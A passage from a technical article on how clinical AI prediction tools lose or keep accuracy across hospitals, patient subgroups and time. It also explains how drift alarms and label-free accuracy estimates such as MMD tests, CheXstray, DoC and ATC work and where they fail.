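This time, performance was about as good as Epic had reported from its own three validation sites, where AUROCs were 0.83 to 0.86. The 0.89 that Dutta and colleagues found in Massachusetts also came from a locally trained model. Version 2 outperformed version 1, which Wong, Currey and colleagues kept running in the background at the same four sites, where it had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The comparison may somewhat overstate version 2's advantage, because its alerts were live and could prompt the cultures and antibiotics that define sepsis in the study. It is somewhat reassuring that the share of patients with sepsis did not change after the switch.

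A higher AUROC did not always come with a higher PPV. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and specificity, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The table also excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using early scores until one is available. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. A doctor at the bedside would regard those patients as missed, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity from 0.60 to about 0.42 at Michigan and 0.54 at Emory. Some hospitals draw blood sooner than others, so the same exclusion rule raises the measured sensitivity more at some hospitals than at others.

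### Why the same score means different things

The score that gives 60% sensitivity is the highest score that 60% of patients with sepsis reach before onset. It was 37 at Emory and 14 at Michigan.

One likely reason is where sepsis begins. A patient who arrives with an infection may already have a fever and low blood pressure, which most other people in the emergency department do not. A patient who develops sepsis in the second week after major surgery may have had abnormal readings for days, but so have many patients on the same ward who never develop it. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting the first kind of case. They also suggest that more complex patients at the referral hospitals and the missing blood counts may have contributed, but they did not test these explanations separately. Where sepsis begins can't fully explain the difference, because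 Michigan and Oregon had similar shares of cases starting in the emergency department but needed thresholds of 14 and 29.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to remove the difference. It adjusts the model to how inputs relate to sepsis at that hospital, but it can't add early signs that the records do not contain. If most local patients with a certain pattern of readings never develop sepsis, a well-fitted model should give that pattern a low score, even for the few who do. Fitting the model at each hospital also produces a somewhat different scale. Because the scores are not probabilities, a 30 in Atlanta may not indicate the same risk as a 30 in Ann Arbor.

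A fixed threshold therefore gives a different sensitivity at each hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, evaluated version 2 without fine-tuning at three hospitals near Boston. It reports that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for initial evaluations, which gave a sensitivity of 62% at these hospitals. At Michigan, a threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases, because even a threshold of 14 catches only 60%. At the other three systems, a threshold of 25 would catch at least 60%, with more false alarms than in the table.

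The best alert threshold can also differ between patient groups within a single organisation. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against specificity was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. At 18, the model still flagged 36% of the latter group, and about four in five of those alerts were false.

Patel and colleagues compare two studies of Epic's End-of-Life Care Index, which predicts death within a year, at a threshold of 45. Sensitivity was 0.23 and specificity 0.98 among adults aged 65 or older in the south-eastern US, compared with 0.63 and 0.70 among patients with metastatic cancer. Both measures differed between the two populations, whereas the prevalence shift formula in the previous section assumes they stay constant. People who die of metastatic cancer have different records from older people who die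 of other causes, so the populations differed in more than their death rates.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

Researchers must reduce each patient's dozens of sepsis scores to one result, and most use the highest score in each stay. With this method, Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86. They then used the same patients, scores and definition of sepsis to check, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 under the first method.

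They blame an asymmetry in the first method. When a patient develops sepsis, the method uses only the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so false alarms on earlier days don't count. For other patients, it uses the highest score from the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The typical stay with sepsis lasted nearly seven days.

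The preprint also reports a simulation of muting, in which an alert silences further alerts for eight hours so that staff receive fewer of them. With muting, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to chance. A false alarm could silence a later, correct alert.

Wong, Currey and colleagues found a smaller gap when they scored predictions individually. With a 12-hour window, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 across the four systems, and staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Longer stays may explain some of Michigan's lower AUROC. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, so a Michigan patient without sepsis had many more chances to trigger a false alarm. But Michigan had the lowest AUROC of the four even with individual predictions, so length of stay probably doesn't explain all of it.

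### Tools moved to different care settings

Two county emergency departments in Houston also used version 1 of the sepsis model. Their patients were 59% Hispanic, 26% Black and mostly poor. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) analysed 145,885 visits from 2023. When an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, the sensitivity was 14.7% and the PPV was 7.6%. When sepsis at any time in the hospital stay counted, the same alerts had a sensitivity of 41.5% and a PPV of 31.4%. The model did much worse in Houston than at Michigan under the six-hour definition, but better under the whole-stay definition.

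Both counts have flaws. The six-hour count classifies 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis as "not sepsis" because the timing didn't match. The whole-stay count treats alerts that came too late as correct, and in half of the stays with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun. Ostermayer and colleagues think the ethnic makeup of their patients probably contributed to the poor result, but their data offer little support for this because they report how often each group had sepsis and not how well the model did in each.

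Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 for its readmission model, which predicts unplanned returns to hospital. In the studies that Patel and colleagues collected, the model reached 0.69 at a hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, despite the different health system and patient population. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, it reached 0.72 for inpatients in general, but only 0.51, about the same as guessing, for 467 patients who went home on intravenous antibiotics.

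Moving the model across the Atlantic lowered its AUROC by about 0.04, while narrowing the patient group to those on home antibiotics within one institution lowered it by about 0.20. The larger drop probably occurred because these patients all have serious infections and recent hospital stays, so inputs that separate high-risk from low-risk patients in a general ward would hardly differ among them. The AUROC can fall this far even if the model's formula is as correct for each patient as before, so the drop doesn't establish that the relation between inputs and readmission had changed.

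Local medical practice can also affect measured performance. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and researchers judged it by concordance, the share of cases in which it agreed with a panel of doctors. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the 96% concordance that IBM publicised for lung cancer with 48.9% in a Korean study of colon cancer, and about 20% among patients aged 70 or older. The comparison is weakened by the difference in cancers, and the Korean figure rises to 65.8% if treatments that Watson listed "for consideration" count as agreement. Disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean that Watson was wrong, because Korean doctors worked under different guidelines and reimbursement rules and might not choose a treatment that would be reasonable in the US.

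Some tools performed well in new hospitals. The Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 across seven studies, close to the 0.80 that Epic reported. At Michigan, its AUROC was 0.80 for both 607 COVID-19 patients and 21,740 other patients, although deterioration was five times as common among the COVID-19 patients. Another study of 392 COVID-19 patients there found 0.79, but a third, of 500 patients, found 0.63. The index's performance therefore varied between studies even for one disease. AUROC also does not measure calibration, so where deterioration is five times as common, the same score may well correspond to a much higher risk.

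### Hospital cues in medical images

An image classifier can fail at a new hospital for reasons unrelated to the patients there. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned features of the hospitals where the images were taken. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports that the model had done well in internal testing, but its performance then differed greatly between hospitals.

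Such a model can exploit anything that identifies a hospital, such as the lettering on the film, the contrast settings or the way technicians position patients. These cues help if pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 X-rays from hospital A, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 2% do. A model that ignores the lungs and gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one will do surprisingly well:

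- In 54.7% of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the sick patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly.
- In 42.7%, both come from the same hospital, so the scores tie, and each tie counts as half.
- In 2.6%, the sick patient comes from B and the healthy one from A, so the model ranks them wrongly.

The AUROC is 0.547 + 0.427/2 = 0.76, which matches the lower end of what Epic claimed for its sepsis model, although this classifier has learned nothing about pneumonia. Within each hospital, the AUROC is 0.50, and it would also be 0.50 at a third hospital if all its images received the same score.

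Testing each hospital separately would expose the problem, as would testing at a hospital that contributed no training data. Testing on held-out images pooled from the same two hospitals would not, because the cue works equally well on them. A real model would learn a mixture of lung disease and hospital cues, so its performance elsewhere would fall less than if it had learned only the hospital cues. This is a form of concept shift, because lettering on the film that indicated a 30% risk in the training data could indicate any risk at another hospital.

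The same mechanism can operate within one hospital. If the sickest patients have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, the look of a portable image predicts disease. A model that relies on that look would lose accuracy if the hospital began using portable machines for everyone.

### Changes over time at one hospital

A model's performance can also decline at a site where it is already in use. Calibration can worsen first, as it did for the kidney-injury models mentioned earlier. Kopanitsa found a similar sequence over a shorter period. The study followed four AI tools at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

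It measured calibration with a slope and an intercept. Researchers convert each predicted probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit a line to the outcomes:

log odds of the outcome = intercept + slope × predicted log odds

A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If the slope is 0.71 and the intercept is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of about 73%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% have an actual risk of about 11%. This miscalibration does not affect the AUROC.

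| Tool | Measure | Before deployment | First 6 months | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | AUROC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| | Calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| | Calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| | Calibration slope | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from CT and MR images | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
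| | Calibration slope | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Calibration of the deterioration and sepsis tools worsened within six months, while their AUROC barely changed, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The imaging tool had the largest drop in AUROC, 0.07, and the smallest in calibration slope. Tracking only calibration would have led a hospital to underestimate that tool's decline.

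Hospitals tend to deploy models that did well in validation, some of them by luck, so a small drop on new patients is normal. Luck would not explain why all four kept declining after the first six months, and a change in the patients doesn't seem to explain it either. For the deterioration tool, the standardised association between calibration and missing inputs was −0.42, compared with −0.05 for changes in patient demographics. The inputs that went missing more often included pending laboratory results and vital signs not yet entered. This suggests acquisition shift, but the evidence is a correlation at one organisation, and anything else that got worse over the same months could have produced it. The tools may also have caused some of the decline, if staff acted on correct warnings and prevented the outcomes.

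Performance does not always decline over short periods. Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's AUROC for every week of their silent test, from March to August 2024, and detected no drift. But the test lasted only five and a half months, and in the four-tool study, calculating the AUROC over the first six months would also have revealed little wrong.

Equipment can cause a much more sudden change, as in the British mammography case described earlier, where recalls tripled after a software update. The jump was visible at once, but recalls don't measure whether the AI tool began to miss more or fewer cancers.

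### Subgroups behind a stable average

The sepsis results near Boston look quite different when divided by age.

| | All patients | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 31,951 | 7,647 | 16,485 | 7,808 |
| Stays with sepsis | 1,049 | 54 | 445 | 550 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | 62% | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| Specificity | 88% | 99% | 91% | 68% |

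The AUROC of 0.86 for all patients does not measure performance among patients over 69, who account for more than half of the sepsis cases. AUROC compares each patient with sepsis to each patient without it, and in about 40% of these pairs, the patient with sepsis is over 69 and the other is younger. Those pairs are presumably easy to rank correctly because older patients tend to get higher scores, so they raise the overall AUROC. Doctors on a geriatric ward have the harder task of telling old patients with sepsis from other old patients.

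The age group for which the model performs worst depends on the measure. AUROC is lowest for patients over 69, and the model raises a false alarm for about a third of those without sepsis. But sensitivity is by far the lowest for patients under 34, even though their AUROC is the highest. Within this younger group, the model usually scores patients with sepsis higher than those without, but scores are low overall, and nearly two-thirds of those with sepsis never reach the threshold of 25. Lowering the threshold for young patients would identify more of these cases, but changing it for older patients would not improve the model's poor ranking of them.

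A later failure in the youngest group would hardly change overall sensitivity. The model caught 19 of that group's 54 patients with sepsis. If it had caught none, overall sensitivity would have fallen from 62% to 60%. If sensitivity among patients over 69 had risen by 3.5 percentage points at the same time, overall sensitivity would not have changed.

In the Massachusetts data, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours of a prediction also varied by department, from 0.90 in the emergency department to 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of risk among very sick patients, nearly all of whom have abnormal readings. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that how informative the inputs are also varies between services in one hospital. In the emergency department,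 95% of the clinical variables differed significantly between patients with and without sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. Significance depends partly on the number of patients, so these percentages may overstate the difference between the services. Scores based on fixed rules were less accurate in services where their variables were less informative, while the accuracy of machine learning models varied less.

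Performance differed less by race. In the Massachusetts study, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.88 for White patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.92 for Black patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues also found no large differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity at their four systems beyond what they would expect from each group's sepsis rate. But sepsis is far more common in old age, so a model can perform much worse for old patients and still follow the expected pattern.

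Performance is also hard to measure in small groups. The 35% sensitivity among young patients near Boston is based on only 54 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 24% to 49%. Finding those cases required data from every eligible stay at three hospitals over two and a half months. A single hospital of average size could need most of a year to collect as many, and by then the model's inputs or the patients might have changed again.

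## Experiments with alarms for changes in the data

A drift alarm doesn't need diagnoses, so a hospital can run one as soon as a few hundred new patients have arrived. The alarm is direct evidence only that the data changed. Researchers test these alarms by altering or re-sorting images. Because they know what they changed and have the labels, they can measure how often the alarm detects the change and whether the model got worse.

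### How a drift alarm works

For an image classifier, a typical alarm has six steps:

1. **Reference sample.** The hospital picks, say, 200 images from a period or dataset in which it knows how well the model performed.
2. **Monitoring window.** It collects 200 recent images, or all images from the last 30 days.
3. **Representation.** It converts each image into a short list of numbers. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 values, too many to compare reliably with a few hundred patients.
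4. **Distance.** It calculates one number for how much the two samples differ.
5. **Permutation test.** It mixes all 400 images, deals them at random into two groups of 200 and calculates the distance again. It repeats this 999 times. If nothing has changed, "old" and "new" are arbitrary labels, and the real distance should look like the shuffled ones.
6. **Threshold.** If b of the 999 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b) / 1,000. The alarm goes off if this is below a limit, usually 0.05.

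With 11 such shuffles, for example, the p-value is 0.012 and the alarm goes off. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) used the same sample sizes and number of shuffles for chest X-rays.

A limit of 0.05 means about one test in 20 gives an alarm when nothing has changed. A hospital that ran one test a week would get two or three false alarms a year for each model. If the hospital uses the developer's validation data as the reference, the alarm may well go off on the first day simply because the scanners differ.

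### Measuring the distance between two samples

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common choice for step 4. It uses a similarity function k, called a kernel, which is 1 for two identical representations and close to 0 for very different ones:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two lists of numbers, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In words, squared MMD is the average similarity between two old patients, plus the average similarity between two new patients, minus twice the average similarity between an old patient and a new one. In symbols, with x and x′ for old patients and y and y′ for new ones:

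MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

If all three averages are 0.60, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.20 = 0. If the average similarity between old and new patients is only 0.45, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 0.90 = 0.30. With this kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so with enough data it also detects a change in the data's spread when the mean stays the same.

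The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is simpler and handles one number at a time. It finds the cut-off at which the shares of old and new patients below it differ most. If 60% of old patients and 45% of new ones have a risk score under 0.2, and no other cut-off gives a wider gap, the statistic is 0.15. A representation with 64 numbers requires 64 tests, and some would give a low p-value by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the p-value limit by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 64, or about 0.0008.

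### Early experiments outside medicine

Step 3 offers the most options. A hospital can use the raw pixels, the classifier's outputs, or the information that the scanner stores with each image. It can also use the classifier's internal representation, which is the list of numbers it calculates from an image just before its final answer.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several methods for detecting changes in data, using handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They rotated images, added noise or removed many examples of one class, then counted how often Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests detected the change.

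| Data compared | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Images compressed by a neural network | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| The classifier's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The size of the change mattered more than the choice of data. Monitoring outputs detected 82% of large changes with 100 images, but only 54% of small changes with 10,000.

Some alarms detected real changes in the data that did not affect the model's accuracy. In one test, the reference photographs showed objects from angles between 0° and 175°, and the new ones showed the same objects from the other side. The alarm went off, but the classifier was just as accurate. Another alarm went off on the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which had supposedly been split at random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but this did not affect accuracy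 either.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to tell such cases apart. They train a second model to distinguish old images from new ones, have someone label the images that look most typical of the new data, and check the classifier on those. This required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images. A hospital would still need some confirmed diagnoses, which may not exist yet.

### Simulated shifts in retinal images

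Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, applied the same ideas to 130,486 retinal photographs from several hospitals in California. They trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, and simulated shifts by drawing the "new" patients from a single subgroup.

The experiments compared Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the model's outputs, an MMD test with a learned kernel, and a classifier-based test. The classifier-based test, which did best overall, trains a separate neural network to tell old images from new ones and then tries it on images it has not seen. If the network separates them better than chance, the data have changed. The table gives this test's detection rates after training on 1,000 images from each group, next to the retinopathy model's performance in the subgroup.

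| New patients | Detected with 50 images | With 100 | With 500 | Model's sensitivity | Accuracy over five grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the reference | – | – | – | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Only patients with other eye diseases | 97% | 100% | 100% | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Only images of lower, still usable quality | 47% | 81% | 100% | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Only women | 4% | 8% | 4% | 0.66 | 0.88 |

False alarms alone would produce the rates for women. The test needed 30,000 training images to detect that shift 79% of the time, but the model was equally sensitive for women and men and graded women's images slightly more accurately, so missing the shift would have done little harm. The shift to patients with other eye diseases was the easiest to detect. It lowered the model's accuracy over the five grades but raised its sensitivity for disease that needs referral, so whether the model performed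 worse on these patients depends on the measure.

Some shifts were both easy to detect and harmful to performance. With 100 training images, the test detected a shift to an all-White population, and sensitivity among White patients was 0.54. The test needed 2,000 images to detect nearly every shift to Latin American patients, who made up 69% of the original data. Sensitivity ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups, but the lowest figure is based on only 261 test images from Native American patients.

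Before a hospital can use the classifier-based test, it has to collect unlabelled images from the new setting and train a network on them. Tests on the model's outputs don't require this training. They performed as well as the classifier-based test for patients with other eye diseases, where the model's predictions probably changed, but did worse in most of the other simulations.

### Adding scanner metadata

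In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) tested a chest X-ray monitoring system of the same name on examinations from a Spanish hospital, with 2013 as the reference year and 2014 as the monitored year. The system combines image appearance and model outputs with metadata stored alongside each image, including the patient's age and sex, the scanner's manufacturer, the exposure settings and the direction of the X-ray.

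Each day, the system compares the last 30 days with the reference. It calculates a separate statistic for every item and combines them:

score = Σ weight × (statistic − its usual value) / its usual variation

The signs are set so that a lower score means less similarity. Each statistic's weight is its correlation with the model's AUROC in labelled validation data, so the system needs labels only during set-up.

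In one experiment, Soin and colleagues added side-view X-rays to a stream meant for frontal ones, as might happen if a filter failed. The AUROC fell from above 0.90 to about 0.85, and the score fell to about −4. When only side views remained, the AUROC was about 0.75 and the score about −8. Metadata are well suited to detecting this failure, since the scanner records the view.

A second experiment used children's X-rays that had no metadata. When there were three of these for every adult X-ray, the score dropped much further than the AUROC for pneumonia, probably because pneumonia looks similar in children and adults. Soin and colleagues still consider the alarm appropriate, because regulators do not typically clear such tools for children. A hospital might want to know about such a change even if performance holds up.

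The third experiment replaced the usual examinations with difficult ones. The weighted score fell along with the AUROC, while a simple average of the statistics hardly separated the streams. But the difficult cases were sick patients with low model scores and healthy patients with high ones, so the model's outputs were bound to change. The validation data used to set the weights also contained extra difficult cases. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about failures that leave the distribution of model scores unchanged. Performance did not visibly drop in the unaltered 2014 data, so the study had no natural decline to detect.

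Small windows also make the statistics less certain. CheXstray draws 2,500 examinations from each window with replacement, even if the window contains only 150. This makes the statistics comparable from day to day, but resampling 150 examinations does not provide as much information as 2,500 different ones. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024), which describes the system's successor, criticises the original for discarding this uncertainty.

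### Telling prevalence shift from covariate shift

When a hospital's data changes, the right remedy depends on the cause. Recalibration can correct for a change in prevalence, but it may make the tool's probabilities worse if the cause is a new scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method to tell these two causes apart without new labels and tested it on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

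Different alarms detected different shifts. With 1,000 new chest X-rays, an MMD test on image features detected every simulated change in the mix of scanners or in the share of women, but only 65% of simulated increases in pneumonia from 4% to 20% of patients. Tests on the model's outputs were better at detecting changes in prevalence but much worse at detecting the others, with an average detection rate of 60% across the three kinds of change. Using both tests together brought the average close to 100%. The best features came from networks trained on unlabelled images, including one trained only on everyday photographs.

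Once the combined alarm goes off, the method estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs and resamples the labelled reference images to match. For example, if the estimate is 30%, it builds a reference sample in which 30% of patients have the disease. It then repeats the comparison of image features. If the difference has disappeared, the method reports prevalence shift. If the difference remains, there must be covariate shift, and the method compares the outputs again. If resampling has removed a difference in the outputs, the method reports both kinds of shift. Otherwise, it reports covariate shift alone.

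With 500 images, or 250 mammography examinations, the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of covariate shifts on average. It correctly identified simultaneous changes in sex and prevalence 75% of the time. "Disappeared" here means no longer statistically significant, so in a small sample the method can miss a subtle scanner effect and attribute the change to prevalence alone.

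The method also can't distinguish new scanners from new kinds of patients, both of which count as covariate shift, and it has no category for concept shift. In the earlier example of sick patients whose disease did not show in their images, it would wrongly report a fall in prevalence.

### A change that leaves every output intact

Badea and colleagues set out to distinguish alarms about changes in the data from losses in performance. They applied two public chest X-ray models, trained on images from different sources, to a third set of images. They tracked five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

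Both models convert an image into a representation of 1,024 numbers. A final layer then multiplies these by fixed weights and adds them up to give a score for each finding. Different representations can therefore lead to the same scores. Suppose the representation had only two numbers, a and b, and the score was 2a + b. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 2 from b would change the representation and leave the score exactly as it was. The set of all such changes is the null space of the final layer. In general, if W is the table of weights, h the representation and δ a change with Wδ = 0, then:

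W(h + δ) = Wh

The models compute 18 outputs from a representation of 1,024 numbers. Seven of the outputs had weights so close to zero that they were effectively constant. The other 11 leave a null space of 1,013 independent directions in which the representation can move without affecting any output.

Badea and colleagues took the direction in which the reference images varied most and removed the part that would alter an output. They added the remainder, in three sizes, to the representation of every image in each of two models, making six changes that were harmless by construction. The largest difference in any output was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

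An MMD alarm on the representation flagged all six changes. The same kind of alarm on the five output scores flagged none.

By the alarm's own measure of distance, the changes ranked between the 60th and 97th percentiles of the shifts that altered images produced in the same study. The representation alarm could also miss changes because it first reduced the 1,024 numbers to 64. When the researchers put a harmless change outside those 64, the alarm detected it in none of six cases.

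The image shifts were ten kinds of alteration, such as brightness, blur, noise, rotation and lower resolution, each at three strengths. Across these 30 conditions and two models, the representation alarm went off in 97% of cases and the output alarm in 52%. On unaltered images, both went off in 3% to 7% of tests, so ordinary false alarms don't explain the gap. In a typical condition, about 87% of the squared change in the representation lay in directions that could not affect the five scores. But some alterations hardly changed the Brier score, so the representation alarm is not better just because it went off more often.

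The output alarm can detect some changes that the representation alarm misses. Badea and colleagues repeated the work with two models of different designs. Again, the representation alarm flagged all six harmless changes and the output alarm flagged none. The researchers then raised all five scores by a fixed amount, which worsened the Brier score. The output alarm detected the four largest of these six changes and missed the two smallest, while the representation alarm missed all six.

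### Which signals predicted a loss of performance

Badea and colleagues also tested whether the size of a signal could predict how much performance a model lost. For each signal, they fitted a line relating the signal to the loss, using nine kinds of image alteration in one model. They then used the line to predict the loss for the tenth kind in the other model. The table gives the average prediction error divided by the error from always guessing the average loss. Values below 1 mean that the signal improved the predictions.

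| Signal | Brier loss | AUROC loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the predicted probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 |
| MMD of the predicted probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Average change in the raw output scores | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| MMD of the raw output scores | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Average change in the representation | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| MMD of the representation | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| Average change in the pixels | 1.00 | 0.92 |

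For Brier loss, the average change in probability was clearly the best signal. Three output signals did significantly better than both simple guesses that the researchers had chosen in advance. These three signals were the two based on probabilities and the average change in raw scores. Neither of the signals based on representations helped.

The signals ranked quite differently for AUROC loss. The MMD of the representation had the lowest error, but the two output MMDs were almost as good, and the researchers didn't test whether the differences were significant. The average change in probability, the best signal for Brier loss, was worse than having no signal. This makes sense because an equal rise in every patient's probability can worsen the Brier score but not the AUROC, while noise can change the order of patients without changing the average much.

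The ranking of signals is less certain than the result about harmless changes. Before the experiment, the researchers set a minimum average AUROC of 0.75 for their models. The two main models reached only 0.73 and 0.71, but the researchers kept them and disclosed the decision. Weak models don't affect the algebra of the null space, but they could change which signal predicts best. In the two additional models, which exceeded 0.75, the representation signals helped to predict Brier loss after all, with ratios of 0.54 and 0.59, compared with 0.40 for the average change in probability.

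All of the image shifts were synthetic. None changed the patients or the prevalence of disease, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that output tests were better for shifts of that kind. "Harm" in the paper means a worse value on a performance measure, so the experiment provides no evidence about injury to patients. The six changes were harmless only to the models' existing outputs, and the same changes might alter a new output that a developer added to the same representation.

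If a representation alarm goes off but the model's outputs have not changed, Badea and colleagues recommend that the hospital check scanner settings, image processing and data routing. They recommend withdrawing or recalibrating the model only with further evidence from its outputs or from labels, or under a rule set in advance.

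## Experiments with estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Unlike drift alarms, label-free performance estimation methods estimate the model's accuracy, and they do so without labelled data from the new population. The most common ones need only the scores the model already produces. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023) points out that they therefore work with any already trained classifier, whereas some alternatives involve training dozens of extra models.

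Suppose a model estimates each patient's probability of disease as a score between 0 and 1 and flags everyone who scores 0.5 or more. Its confidence is the score for a flagged patient and 1 minus the score for an unflagged one. For example, a patient who scores 0.2 is not flagged, and the model's confidence is 0.8.

### Three estimates from the same scores

Suppose the model is right about 88% of patients in the validation data, where the hospital has labels, and its mean confidence there is 0.92. On new patients, its mean confidence is 0.85. The simplest method takes this last number as the estimate:

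estimated accuracy = mean confidence on new patients = 0.85

A calibrated model is correct for about 90% of the patients for whom its confidence is 0.9, and about 60% of those for whom it is 0.6. Its mean confidence therefore equals its share of correct answers. Researchers use this mean to estimate accuracy, a method they call average confidence or confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE).

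The model in the example was already overconfident on the validation data, by 4 percentage points. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the difference of confidences (DoC), which allows for this. It starts from the validation accuracy and subtracts the drop in mean confidence:

estimated accuracy = 0.88 − (0.92 − 0.85) = 0.81

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, estimates accuracy as the share of patients for whom the model's confidence exceeds a cut-off, instead of averaging the confidence. It sets the cut-off so that this share equals the validation accuracy among validation patients, here 88%. If 79% of the new patients exceed the same cut-off, the estimated accuracy is 0.79.

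Some answers above ATC's cut-off can be wrong. For example, if the model is wrong about 120 of 1,000 validation patients, 120 patients fall below the cut-off, but perhaps only 70 of them are errors. The other 50 errors are above the cut-off and are offset by the 50 correct answers below it. The estimate for new patients is right only if the number of wrong answers above the cut-off still equals the number of correct answers below it. In a simplified mathematical model, Garg and colleagues show that ATC overestimates accuracy if the clearest cases disappear from the new data.

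Both papers tested their methods mainly on everyday photographs. Guillory and colleagues found that when the photographs changed in natural ways, assuming that accuracy stayed the same gave estimates that were off by 23 percentage points on average. Measures of distance between old and new images, including the MMD used in drift alarms, did not reliably predict the loss of accuracy. A regression based on DoC reduced the prediction error by nearly half.

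In the experiments by Garg and colleagues, ATC's average error was between 0.4 and 5.8 points on most datasets. The error was much larger when the new images showed kinds of objects or animals that were missing from the training data, even if they belonged to the same broad categories. The best version of ATC was off by 7 to 18 points on these images, compared with 4 to 10 when the kinds were familiar. A hospital with a new patient population may well be closer to the case with unfamiliar kinds.

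### Calibration and the number of patients

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, proved that average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy if the model is calibrated on the new data. They also derived confidence intervals by treating each answer as a coin toss with its own probability of being right. With n patients and confidences s, the standard error is:

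standard error = √(Σ s(1 − s)) / n

For 200 patients who all have a confidence of 0.85, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy is 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.90. With 5,000 patients, the interval would be about 0.84 to 0.86. Kivimäki and colleagues note that earlier papers tested their estimators on thousands or tens of thousands of examples at a time, while most practical monitoring needs estimates from a few hundred.

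These intervals account for chance but not for poor calibration. In experiments on synthetic data under covariate shift, average confidence often beat DoC and ATC, but the ranking depended heavily on the case. The error in the accuracy estimates usually rose with the calibration error.

Calibration on the original patients may not carry over to new ones. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, refit the calibration to the new mix of patients. Refitting helps only if the relation between inputs and disease has stayed the same.

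### Confident mistakes

All three methods fail if the model is confident but wrong. Suppose the model in the example is right about 800 of 1,000 new patients, so the estimates of 0.85, 0.81 and 0.79 are reasonable. If 200 of the patients it correctly and confidently called healthy instead had a disease that does not show in their images, as in the earlier example, the estimates would stay the same but the accuracy would fall to 0.60.

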